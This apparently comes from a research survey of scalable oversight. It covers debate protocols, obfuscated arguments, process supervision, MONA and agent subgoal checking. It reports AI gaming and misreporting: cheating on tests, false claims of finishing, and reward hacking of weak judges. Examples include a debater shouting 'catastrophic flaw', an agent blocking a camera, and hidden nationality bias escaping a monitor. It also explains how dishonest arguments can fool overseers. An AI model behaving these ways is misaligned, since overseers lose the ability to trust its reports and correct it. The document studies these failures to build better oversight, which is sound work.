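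When a conclusion needs all of its premises, correlated errors can make it more likely that every premise is true. Ten independent premises that are each 95% likely to be true have about a 60% chance of all being true. If the premises aren't independent, that chance can be anywhere from 50% to 95%, and errors that tend to occur together raise it. Someone who knows only the ten separate probabilities therefore can't work out the probability of the whole. Shared errors are most dangerous when people count several pieces of evidence as backups for each other.

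Bowkis and colleagues identify three sources of correlation. Agents share their training and sometimes their weights (the numbers a model learns in training), human reviewers share biases, and studies share methods and assumptions. Checking studies in pairs may miss some correlations. Suppose three studies are each as likely to be wrong as right, and either none or exactly two of them are wrong. Knowing whether one study is wrong gives no information about either of the others alone, but knowing this for two of them determines whether the third is wrong.

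Their second criticism is about the pieces themselves. Amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling all assume that a person can judge each piece correctly. But some pieces stay fuzzy, meaning they have no clear standard of success, and people may consistently misjudge them. "How relevant is this experiment to whether the new system is scheming?" is a small question, but experts may still disagree on the answer. If the answer is too optimistic, the error carries upward into every assessment that relies on the experiment.

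This is an argument, not an experimental result, but some of the behaviour it concerns already occurs. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' reports that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had finished in 29% of samples. A main agent that sends parts of an impossible task to ten copies of the same model could easily get several false reports that agree.

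Bowkis and colleagues think splitting still helps if each piece is easier to judge than the whole, but they consider it an open question how often that is true of safety research. They suggest testing whether agents can predict groups of related events, which would show directly whether the agents combine correlated evidence well. They also suggest having an agent produce a few new studies that capture what a large body of research found, and scoring them by how well a second agent can predict the original conclusions from them. People would then have fewer pieces to combine. Having an agent pick out the most important existing studies would also leave fewer pieces, but people would have to trust its choice.

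## Debate, and long arguments in which every step looks right

Overseers seldom have conclusive grounds for every step of a long task. More often, they have grounds to think each step is very likely right. Conclusive grounds for each step are also conclusive for all the steps together, but when each step is only probable, the support for all of them weakens as steps are added.

Suppose an argument has 50 steps, each 99% likely to be correct. The chance that all 50 are correct depends on how the errors relate to each other:

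| How the errors fall | Chance that every step is correct |
|---|---|
| Never together, so that at most one step is wrong | 50% |
| Independently | 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61% |
| Always together | 99% |

The top and bottom rows are the limits. The chance of at least one error cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances, 50 × 1% = 50%, and the whole argument cannot be more reliable than any single step. With 100 steps at 99%, the lower limit on the argument's reliability drops to zero, so an argument can be certain to contain an error even though each step, taken alone, is 99% likely to be right.

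Here the whole fails because one of the justifications is mistaken, whereas in interference every justification can be true when the overseer hears it.

### The preface paradox

In 1965 the philosopher D. C. Makinson described an author who has carefully checked every claim in their book and believes each one. The author also knows that nearly all long books contain mistakes, so they admit in the preface that this one surely does too. Each of these beliefs seems reasonable, but they can't all be true. If the book makes 300 claims, each 99% likely to be right and independent of the others, the chance that it has no errors is only about 5%.

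Henry Kyburg had already raised a similar problem with a lottery. Exactly one of 1,000 tickets will win, so each ticket has a 99.9% chance of losing. If a high enough probability makes a belief reasonable, it is reasonable to believe of each ticket that it will lose. Joining these beliefs gives the conclusion that no ticket will win, which is false. Kyburg concluded that the mistake is joining the beliefs, and he later called the urge to do so "conjunctivitis". On his view, someone can reasonably accept A and reasonably accept B without being entitled to accept A-and-B.

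Philosophers who want to keep the joining principle usually deny that high probability is enough for belief. Some say that purely statistical grounds never justify believing that a particular ticket will lose. This works better for the lottery than for the preface, since a book's author has ordinary evidence for each claim, such as documents and witnesses. Hannes Leitgeb requires a belief to be stable, meaning that its probability stays high when the believer learns anything compatible with their other beliefs. People can safely join stable beliefs, but someone who writes a long book may have to stop believing many of its claims. Others would drop yes-or-no belief and talk only about probabilities.

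Overseers can't entirely take that last option, because they have to approve or refuse each step. Kyburg's view describes their position well. Someone who approves every step that is at least 99% likely to be safe can consistently refuse the plan as a whole. For the approvals to guarantee 95% confidence in a 50-step plan, however the errors depend on each other, each step would have to be at least 99.9% likely to be safe.

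### Following one path through an argument

Checking millions of steps to that standard may be impossible. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a way for a person to judge a very large argument by looking at a small part of it. Two AI models answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which model gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and both models train by playing it many times.

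"AI safety via debate" gives an example in which two models debate where a user should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali. Alice replies that the user's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge can settle the debate by checking one fact about passports, without comparing beaches, prices and weather. The debate has followed a single path through the tree of all possible arguments and counterarguments.

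An honest debater should be able to steer that path to a flaw. Irving and colleagues show how with the task of counting primes. Suppose Alice says that there are 19 primes from 1 to 64, when there are 18. She has to divide her count between the two halves of the range, and Bob chooses the half that he knows is wrong:

| Range | Alice's count | How Alice divides it |
|---|---|---|
| 1–64 | 19 | 11 in 1–32, 8 in 33–64 |
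| 33–64 | 8 | 4 in 33–48, 4 in 49–64 |
| 49–64 | 4 | 1 in 49–56, 3 in 57–64 |
| 57–64 | 3 | 2 in 57–60, 1 in 61–64 |
| 57–60 | 2 | 1 in 57–58, 1 in 59–60 |
| 57–58 | 1 | 57 is prime, 58 is not |

The judge divides 57 by 3, gets 19, and rules for Bob. This took six additions and one check of a number. For a range of a billion numbers, it would take about 30 additions. Bob could always continue because if a total is wrong, the count for at least one half must also be wrong. If Alice had given the true total, she could have defended it at every step.

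The judge can easily check the combination claim here by seeing whether two counts add up to a third. Amplification left that claim to whoever combined the answers, whereas a debater has a reason to attack it, though the rules have to allow the attack. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people arguing about physics problems, and found that a dishonest debater could make several true claims that were misleading together. The honest debater had to choose one claim to challenge, and none of them was false. Barnes and Christiano therefore added a question to each round about which answer to the main question the claims supported. In the storage plan, Bob would need this question to object that the deletion removes the backups, because "the database is intact" and "backups exist" are both true at the start.

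Irving and colleagues prove that debate between perfect players, with a judge who only has to do quick calculations, can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. They call this an analogy, since real models can't play perfectly. The proposal depends on their claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they say researchers have to test case by case.

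### A flaw that nobody can find

In the prime-counting debate, Bob could tell which half was wrong. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument in which neither debater can tell which part is wrong. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, so the argument must have a flaw, but it is too large to search. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument.

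A small example from logic shows how to make one. Alice wants to defend a false claim F. She chooses three unrelated statements A, B and C, each of which seems to both debaters to have a 50% chance of being true. She argues for F from A and "if A, then F". She then splits each of these in two:

- A follows from "if B, then A" and "if that conditional is true, then A".
- "If A, then F" follows from "if C, then (if A, then F)" and "if that conditional is true, then (if A, then F)".

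Every inference is valid, and exactly one of the four final premises is false:

| Facts | The false premise |
|---|---|
| A is false, B is true | If B, then A |
| A is false, B is false | If (if B, then A), then A |
| A is true, C is true | If C, then (if A, then F) |
| A is true, C is false | If (if C, then (if A, then F)), then (if A, then F) |

Each of the rows that name a premise is equally likely, so each premise has a 75% chance of being true. Someone who assumed the premises were independent would calculate a 32% chance that all four are true, but the real chance is zero. If Alice keeps splitting until there are 1,024 premises, each is 99.9% likely to be true, and the chance that all are true is still zero. This is Kyburg's lottery paradox applied to the premises of an argument. A judge who checks one of the 1,024 premises at random will find nothing wrong 1,023 times out of 1,024.

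Bob can say only that each premise has a small chance of being false, and a dishonest Bob could say the same about a sound argument. In both cases, the judge sees a long argument, and one debater says an error is unlikely while the other says there must be one.

Barnes and Christiano give another example with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that has no known factors, though a quick test shows that it must have some. A dishonest debater picks a number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but reliably picking the right one for each successive range would mean factoring the number. Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would defeat debate, because the honest debater could probably convince the judge that the proof behind the quick test is much easier to search for errors than the dishonest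 debater's argument.

Honest and obfuscated arguments were harder to tell apart in physics. As far as the researchers could see, they could build an obfuscated argument for every question they studied. Honest arguments were also long and fragile. Two honest trees had around 30 points each with less than half filled in, and the debaters' largest disagreement about any final point was roughly 100% against 96%. To favour the honest side, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single point, which is probably too much to ask. An expert may recognise a suspicious argument from having solved many similar problems, but that experience is hard to turn into steps a judge can check.

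Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can be trusted only with arguments that are small enough to search for flaws, or robust enough that it would take many flaws to make them fail. Later researchers have developed a method for each kind.

### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) uses a searchable argument. Its protocols guarantee that the debater defending the correct answer has the larger expected payoff, even if that debater can do only limited computation. The guarantee requires debaters to write out the complete argument, down to steps that a person can judge. In software, for example, a model would have to document why every piece of its code works.

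This defeats the trick with RSA-2048, because the dishonest debater would have to go through all the possible factors and would never finish. If someone does write out a flawed argument in full, the opponent can go through it step by step, and the judge may then need to answer only one question.

The debaters' work still grows with the size of the whole argument. If each claim has 99 subclaims and the argument is three levels deep, the debaters must write out 99³ = 970,299 final claims. Debate was attractive partly because it promised to avoid this. Barnes and Christiano also point out that if there is enough computing power to go through every step, a model trained to imitate a human checker could read the whole proof without a debate.

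### Prover–estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, choose the robustness option. In their version, Bob estimates how likely each claim is to be true instead of finding the flaw, and Alice, the prover, has to show that his estimates are wrong.

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that the answer is yes.
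2. Alice says whether Bob's latest estimate is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims. This also fixes a probability for each subclaim on its own.
4. A trusted random process draws one combination from Bob's probabilities, and an agreed rule turns it into an answer to the claim. Alice gains if this answer departs from Bob's earlier estimate in the direction she named, and loses if it departs in the other direction.
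5. Alice chooses the subclaim to split next. At the last level, human judgement replaces the random draw.

Suppose Bob thinks a program is 90% likely to work. Alice says this is too high and splits the claim into two parts that must both be true. If Bob then gives a 60% chance that both are true, Alice gains an average of 0.3 (0.9 − 0.6) times the stake for that round. The stakes rise each round, so an honest Alice who catches Bob late can more than recover her earlier losses.

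This protects Bob against the argument with 1,024 premises. He can say that each premise is 99.9% likely to be true and that there is no chance that all of them are true, because he also assigns probabilities to combinations of premises. Alice can profit only by naming a premise where his probability is wrong and saying whether it is too high or too low, which she can't do if she can't find the flaw either.

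But Bob could use the same defence dishonestly, against a sound argument. If Alice has 50 true premises, he can give each a 2% chance of being false and assume that exactly one of them is. The whole argument then appears certain to fail, although he is only 2% off on any premise she might choose. To rule this out, the protocol requires Alice's argument to be stable. At each split, let the answer to every subclaim be wrong with probability at most ε, with any dependence between the errors. The split is ρ-stable if

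P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε, for every ε.

For a conclusion that needs all of its parts, this is the same sum as in the 50-step example:

| Rule for reaching the conclusion | ρ | Greatest chance of overturning it if each part has a 1% chance of error |
|---|---|---|
| All 50 steps must be right | 50 | 50% |
| Most studies must agree, and 50 of 99 do | 50 | 50% |
| Most studies must agree, and two-thirds do | 4 | 4% |

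In the last row, about a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong at the same time to reverse the majority.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results for debates with *d* levels. Suppose that Alice can split the question stably and can answer every subclaim. If she is honest, her expected payoff is then at least

1/ρᵈ⁺¹,

whatever Bob does. And for any strategy Alice might use, stable or not, there is a strategy for Bob that keeps her average payoff to at most

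P(Alice's answer is right)/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η,

where η can be as small as one likes if Bob does more computation. So where a suitable split exists, training that rewards Alice for winning should lead her to answer correctly on nearly all questions. With ρ = 4 and three levels, the honest payoff is only 1/256, so it may take hundreds of debates to get a useful training signal.

The proof has practical limits. Bob's computation grows with 2³ᵠ, where *q* is the number of subclaims at each split. This is 512 for three subclaims and more than a billion for ten. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove only that a good strategy for Bob exists. Their construction requires the true answers, so nobody can run it, and training has to find something similar. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem by defining stability with the separate probability of each subclaim instead of conditional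 probabilities.

The stability condition excludes many good arguments. One false step ruins a mathematical proof, so ρ is as large as the number of steps. Splitting the proof in half repeatedly does not help, because each split has ρ = 2 and a 64-step proof needs six levels of splitting, so ρ for the whole proof is still 2⁶ = 64. If Alice knows only fragile arguments, the protocol rejects her claim even when it is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving mathematical claims to software that checks proofs.

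Many agent plans are fragile in the same way because every step has to work. To defend the storage plan, Alice would need redundancy, such as a second set of backups or several different tests of the new copy. The redundancy would also make the plan safer.

### How far debate can go

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a later, simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice splits a claim into subclaims and says which are true. If Bob objects that the conclusion is too sensitive to small errors, she loses. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities he calculates from the structure of the argument.

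Suppose Alice says that two-thirds of the papers in a field support an assumption, when in fact no majority does. At least a quarter of the papers she counts as supporting it must then be false examples, so a random choice among them catches one at least 25% of the time. Bob doesn't need to know which papers are wrong. With three levels of this kind, a single debate catches a false answer with probability at least

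(1/4)³ = 1/64.

About 191 debates would give a 95% chance of catching it, while the full tree has 970,299 final claims. Unlike the earlier theorem, this result holds for each question, not just on average, and each debater's best strategy is to play honestly whatever the other does.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box, meaning that it can learn a person's answer to a question only by asking. Such a protocol must ask on the order of ρᵈ questions. For a 50-step argument in which every step must be right, that is about as many questions as steps. Within this model, Barnes and Christiano were therefore right that debate can't check long, fragile arguments by asking a person only a few questions.

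Both protocols also take the combination claim for granted. The parties agree on the rule for combining subanswers before the debate starts, and the proofs assume that right subanswers always give the right conclusion. If the parties wrongly agree that a storage plan is safe whenever the database is intact and the backups exist, debate will verify those two facts and approve the plan. Bowkis and colleagues' objection about combining correlated evidence applies here too. Stability limits the damage from correlated errors only after someone has found the right rule.

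### Experiments with debate

Recent experiments mostly test whether debate helps a weaker judge, not whether debaters can find one flaw in a very long argument. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people to judge claims about ten scientific and technological topics. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite answers, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. For comparison, some judges questioned a single model that argued for one answer, a set-up called consultancy.

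| Judge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% correct | 57.6% correct |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

The gain for people is substantial, but the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing and ended less than eight points above it. The drop for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance (p = 0.068). Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the p-value was 1.0, so this result is no real evidence for their claim. Taking a weighted vote among several people raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

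The judge's ability may explain some of the mixed results. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found that debate beat consultancy on code, logic and mathematics when the weak judge was above a certain level of capability. A judge below that level may be unable to use a good criticism.

Debate is mainly proposed as a training method, and Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested it as one in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. When the judge alone supplied the reward, the model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes (reward hacking), so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. In the debate version, a debater called Alice wrote a solution, a second called Bob criticised it, and the judge then decided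 whether Alice's final answer was correct.

| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on unseen problems |
|---|---|
| Weak judge alone | 72.6% |
| Weak judge after a debate | 74.7% |
| Known correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the weak judge and the correct answers. It also kept accuracy near its peak as training continued, which Kenton and colleagues consider more important than the two-point gain. When nobody has the correct answers, developers can't see when accuracy peaks, so they can't tell when to stop training.

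Bob also learned to exploit the judge. Without a word limit on his criticisms, he wrote more and more and won almost every debate. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a blog post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, report that even with a limit he used bold type and capital letters, and insisted that Alice's solution had a catastrophic flaw. Limits of up to 150 words kept training stable, but a real flaw in a long argument might take more words than that to explain.

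Prover–estimator debate has been less successful when tested. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models with one to eight billion parameters to debate questions about long passages of text. In the main experiment with the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 0.6. The prover barely changed, and its subclaims often had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support. In a sample debate, the estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level, even though it had the original passage.

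Guan and Hou don't think this refutes the theory. Their models were small, their debates were shallow, and they didn't measure obfuscation. But the results show that rewarding the right behaviour is not enough to make a model learn it, and a theorem about stable splits is of little use if the prover can't produce sensible ones.

### A safety argument built on debate

In 2025 Marie Buhl and three colleagues sketched a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe to use) for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. They consider the danger that the agent sabotages the research, for example by reporting false results. Their case rests on four claims: the agent has become good at debate, this skill implies that it is mostly honest, it will stay honest during use, and the company can tolerate some errors.

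The last claim is necessary because debate makes false answers unlikely but can't rule them out. A company could tolerate an occasional wrong result in a series of experiments it will repeat, but not one that leads it to delete its only backups. Brown-Cohen and colleagues see their protocol as a contribution to the theory behind such a case and say many gaps remain.

The case also needs all four claims to be true, so strong evidence for each one can still leave considerable doubt about the whole.

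### What the judge learns

When Alice wins a debate, the judge has a reason to believe her answer, because a capable Bob would probably have exposed a flaw if it were wrong. But Bob's failure doesn't explain why the answer is right, just as the length of a flagpole's shadow doesn't explain the flagpole's height. Irving and colleagues draw the same distinction when they say that the reason for the answer may be the whole tree of arguments, and that a single path is only evidence about that tree.

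Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a debate about a large code change. Bob challenges one function, then one call from that function to a library, and finally the version of the library that the company uses. The judge looks up the version and finds that Alice is right. Her being right makes it more likely that the change works, but the library version is a tiny part of why it works.

The features that reduce the judge's work in a debate also leave the judge with little information that explains the answer. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures that work by how many bits of the transcript the judge has to read, and finds that very few can be enough even for complex tasks. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the judge had to rule on Alice's final answer and not on her reasoning.

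A debate that Alice loses can be more informative than one she wins. If Bob says that the storage plan deletes the backups before the move, the judge can check the schedule and see why the plan is unsafe, because one broken condition is enough to explain the danger. Suppose Alice then changes the plan so that the agent confirms the move before deleting anything. If Bob spends the next debate questioning whether the new host is cheaper, and loses, the judge has a better reason to trust the plan but may never hear why the confirmation has to come first.

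## Approving an agent's steps one at a time

In debate, the judge rules on an answer a model has already given. Overseers can also judge an agent's steps as it takes them, either to train the agent or to decide whether it may continue. This keeps each decision small, but a step can be correct without being useful, and some steps are acceptable only if the agent does something else first.

### Marking the steps of a solution

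Outcome supervision gives a model feedback only on its final result, while process supervision gives it feedback on every step. Researchers first compared the two on mathematics problems. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, found that both led to about the same share of right answers on grade-school problems, but that process feedback reduced reasoning mistakes more. They recommended outcome feedback where people can evaluate results reliably and completely, and process feedback elsewhere.

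Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, repeated the comparison with a stronger model and harder problems. People labelled 800,000 steps from 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral, and a reward model learned to predict the labels. The solution it rated highest, out of many for each problem, was correct for 78.2% of 500 test problems. On 234 questions from newer exams, it scored 72.9%, against 63.8% for a reward model trained on outcomes and 61.3% for a majority vote.

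To score a whole solution, Lightman and colleagues multiplied the probabilities for its steps:

P(every step is correct) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ.

This calculation doesn't assume that errors are independent. The labels stopped at the first mistake in each solution, so the model learned roughly how likely a step is to be correct when all the earlier ones are. Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance that every step is correct.

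Mathematics is well suited to judging steps one at a time, because each step has to follow from the earlier ones. Anyone who marks a step as correct has judged how it connects to those before it, and if every step is correct, so is the answer. An agent's actions are different, because whether an action such as deleting old backups is acceptable depends partly on what the agent will do next.

Even in mathematics, correct steps may not lead to a solution. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that step labels show whether a step is correct, but not necessarily whether the model is on the right path. Suppose a solver has reached 5*x* = 6*x* − 14 and multiplies both sides by 3. The new equation is true, but the solver is no closer to *x* = 14.

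### When good marks lead to a bad plan

Lightman and colleagues used their reward model only to choose between finished solutions. Training a model to get high scores for its steps is riskier. *VeriGate* (2026), summarising later experience, reports that step scores help a model learn which parts of its work were good, but that a model trained directly on them can exploit quirks in the reward model without reasoning any better.

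Feedback on results can also teach a model to judge steps, though not reliably. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that several models trained only to judge whole solutions became better at finding the faulty step. But one of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, quickly improved at judging whole solutions and later got worse at judging steps. It had probably learned a shortcut for telling that a solution was wrong without finding the faulty step.

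*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) gives an exact condition for when step rewards lead to the best results. At each point, every action that maximises the total step reward from then on must also maximise the final outcome. The condition fails if step rewards rank a worse action above a better one, and can also fail if they rank the two equally.

The storage plan shows how easily this happens. Suppose an overseer gives one point for each job that was justified in the starting state, and subtracts 0.1 for every action to discourage wasted effort:

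| Plan | Points | Safe? |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the backups, move the database | 2 − 0.2 = 1.8 | No |
| Move the database, confirm the move, delete the backups | 2 − 0.3 = 1.7 | Yes |

The plans would tie if not for the penalty, which makes the unsafe plan win. Each mark seems reasonable, but the marks don't account for the purpose of the confirmation.

One known remedy, potential-based shaping, is to assign every state a value Φ and reward each action with the change it makes:

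Φ(state after) − Φ(state before).

Over a whole plan, these rewards add up to Φ(end) − Φ(start). If Φ is the same for all end states, no choice of steps can earn extra reward, so adding these rewards to a reward for the outcome doesn't change which plan is best. But this works only when someone can already reward the outcome correctly, and overseers of long tasks often can't.

### Rewarding a forecast instead of a result

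In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) start from the opposite assumption, that the final reward may be wrong in ways nobody notices. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", is a method for reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries different actions and training makes it more likely to repeat those that earned a reward.

The method targets what the researchers call multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through an unwanted strategy with at least two steps that are each necessary.

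Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such strategies because it credits an action with the rewards that come later. It trains the agent to choose the action at step *i* that maximises

*r*ᵢ + the expected value of (*r*ᵢ₊₁ + *r*ᵢ₊₂ + …),

where *r*ᵢ is the immediate reward. MONA replaces the later rewards with the overseer's approval *a*ᵢ, so the agent maximises

*r*ᵢ + *a*ᵢ.

Training then works as follows:

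1. The agent takes an action.
2. Without seeing what happens next, the overseer forecasts how much the action will help with the rest of the task. This forecast is the approval.
3. Training makes the action more or less likely in future, depending on the immediate reward and the approval.
4. The agent continues, but whatever it earns later has no effect on how training treats the earlier action.

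The agent can still learn long plans, because an overseer who understands a plan will approve of its first step. But the agent gains nothing from an early step whose benefit the overseer doesn't foresee.

In one of the researchers' experiments, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Another model marked the tests for correctness, but not for how much they covered, and the program's reward depended on how many of the tests it passed. The marks for the tests counted for a tenth as much as those for the program. With invented scores, the choice might look like this:

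| Tests | Reward for the tests | Reward for the program | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Trivial | 0.09 | 1.00 | 1.09 |

Ordinary training compares the total rewards and so favours trivial tests. When MONA trains the model to write tests, it compares only the 0.10 for thorough tests with the 0.09 for trivial ones, so it favours thorough tests.

Farquhar and colleagues tried both methods in three environments:

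| Environment | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests, then a program | The model wrote trivial tests and programs that did badly on separate, better tests. | The model earned a lower measured reward but wrote better programs. |
| Summarise a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary | Nationality still affected the decisions, although a monitor found almost no mention of it in the summaries. | Nationality did not affect the decisions, which were about as accurate as they could be without it. |
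| Push one of two boxes into a hole, on a small grid where a camera ends the game after the first box | The agent blocked the camera and scored with both boxes. | The agent pushed in one box. |

In each environment, both methods used the same rewards for the same steps. Ordinary training therefore produced reward hacking in spite of process supervision, because it still credited early steps with later rewards. (A fourth environment, in which two agents bid in auctions, was inconclusive. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the agents to collude, but the agents never settled on doing so.)

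MONA doesn't help with reward hacking inside a single step. A model can still write a program that handles only the tested cases, or tell an overseer what they want to hear. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend making each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately.

### What the overseer has to understand

The drawback of MONA is that an agent won't learn good strategies that its overseer can't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which top players at first thought looked like a blunder. They think an agent trained with MONA would be unlikely to find such a move, and they advised against using the method on early-2025 AI systems, whose mistakes did limited harm.

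The agent can still surpass its overseer, because people can often recognise a good step they would not have thought of. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval for each action equals the reward an expert could expect to earn by taking over after it, the trained agent does at least as well as the expert.

Filan (2025) interviewed David Lindner, one of the researchers, in *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, and doubted that move 37 was a good example, since Lee and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it. Filan suggested training a Go program on the judgement of a strong amateur to measure how far it could surpass the amateur.

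How much of the plan the overseer must understand depends on how they make the forecast. Farquhar and colleagues list several options, from safer to riskier. In the safest, the overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves, so they need a complete plan of their own. In the next, which the researchers expect to be the right choice in many cases, the overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues, without having to know exactly how.

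This second option can fail because the forecasts for different steps may assume different plans. In the storage example, an overseer could approve deleting the backups while assuming the database stays where it is, and approve moving the database while assuming the backups still exist. Either plan would be fine, but the agent then takes both steps, a combination nobody considered. MONA removes the agent's incentive to exploit what the overseer overlooks, but an overseer who overlooks interference between steps will train the agent to overlook it too.

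Looking at real results would expose this kind of mistake, but it would also bring back the problem that MONA solves. In a variant of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decision that a fixed copy of the model made from each summary, and nationality began to affect decisions again.

Asking a better forecaster can have the same effect. Traders in a prediction market might foresee that a plan will earn a high reward and bid up its price, without the overseer learning that the reward comes from something unwanted. As Filan explained in the interview, MONA works if the overseer doesn't foresee the high reward, or foresees both the reward and the bad way of getting it. It fails if the overseer knows that the plan will score well but not why.

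Lindner thought this middle case was less likely than the other two. Filan was less sure, and pointed out that an agent can hand work to a company or a program whose methods the overseer can't follow. Many current agents do something similar whenever they start a subagent. An overseer may have good reason to expect the subagent to complete its task, but know little about how it will do so.

Whether the agent learns anything useful also depends on the quality of the forecast. In the box-pushing game, Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the approval. The agent then had to plan several steps ahead by itself to do the task well, but planning too far ahead brought the reward hacking back. Even with large errors, though, the agent did the task as intended when it planned an intermediate number of steps ahead.

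Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced the exact approval in that game with approval from small models that had learned to predict good and bad behaviour:

| Training | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (original data) | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval (original data) | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval (best new run) | 0.0% | 11.9% |

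The last row is weak evidence that MONA stays safe with an imperfect overseer. The agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and Heath points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has no opportunity to hack. The result does show that an overseer can prevent reward hacking in a way that also prevents most of the useful work.

### How agents check their subgoals in 2026

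Most systems that supervise agents at work check whether the agent has visibly reached its current subgoal, which is a simpler test than a forecast. *ScopeAct* (Zhang, 2026) describes an agent that operates a phone. A large model splits the user's request into subgoals, each with a completion condition such as "stop when the saved expense is displayed". A smaller, cheaper model then chooses the taps and swipes.

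When the small model reports that it has met the condition, a program makes a few basic checks, such as whether the model has entered the required text, and the agent goes on to the next subgoal. The large model steps in only if the small one gets stuck, repeats itself or takes 12 actions without finishing. After the last subgoal, the large model compares the state of the phone with the original request and adds subgoals for anything missing.

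ScopeAct completed 96.3% of its test tasks, compared with 92.8% for the best of ten other systems, and called the large model about five times per task. It cost between an eighth and a quarter as much as the six most successful competitors that relied on paid models. It was cheaper partly because the large model doesn't check each completed subgoal, so the model usually can't detect that two subgoals don't fit together until the final review.

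*LEASH* (Wang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) also lets a weaker model do the work until it seems likely to fail. A manager model sets subgoals that it can verify from screenshots, and after each attempt decides whether to move on, continue or revise the subgoal. Meanwhile, the system compares the weaker model's internal activity with records of its past successes and failures. If the activity is too similar to the failures, a stronger model takes over. The weaker model then monitors the stronger one, and every three steps it can make the stronger model reconsider its next action.

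On a benchmark of computer tasks, this combination succeeded 73.66% of the time, compared with 72.90% when the stronger model, Claude Opus 5, did everything, and it cost 19.2% less. There is little sign, however, that escalation made the agent more reliable than the stronger model alone. The warning signal is also a limited guide to whether the whole task will succeed, because a step is recorded as a success if its subgoal was completed, even if the task later failed.

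*StructAgent* (2026) separates the two kinds of checking more strictly. One verifier is instructed to judge only the current subgoal. When the agent reports that it has finished, another verifier checks the final state against the user's request. The system withholds the agent's reasoning, plan and subgoals from this second verifier so that it won't inherit a misunderstanding from them. If the success criteria that a model wrote at the start conflict with the request, the verifier has to follow the request.

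Checks of this kind look at the state of a screen or a file. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) points out that reward models and process supervision usually judge model-produced text instead. An overseer who opens the backup folder has better reason to believe the backups exist than one who reads "the backups exist" in a report. But opening the folder only confirms that they exist now, and another subagent could still change or delete them.

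### Passing the subgoals and failing the task

*SkillHorizon* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents meet most of their subgoals and still fail, using 1,050 simulated business tasks of increasing size. In each task, later activities depend on earlier results and on shared resources, and some changes make earlier work out of date. The researchers counted how many subgoals an agent had met by the end and checked whether the whole task met all its requirements, including those that link one result to another.

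| Model | Local goals met, smallest tasks | Local goals met, largest tasks | Whole tasks completed, smallest | Whole tasks completed, largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 95.5% | 73.4% | 90.0% | 52.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 88.9% | 56.1% | 74.8% | 26.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 94.3% | 48.9% | 82.9% | 22.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 92.3% | 21.3% | 78.6% | 8.1% |
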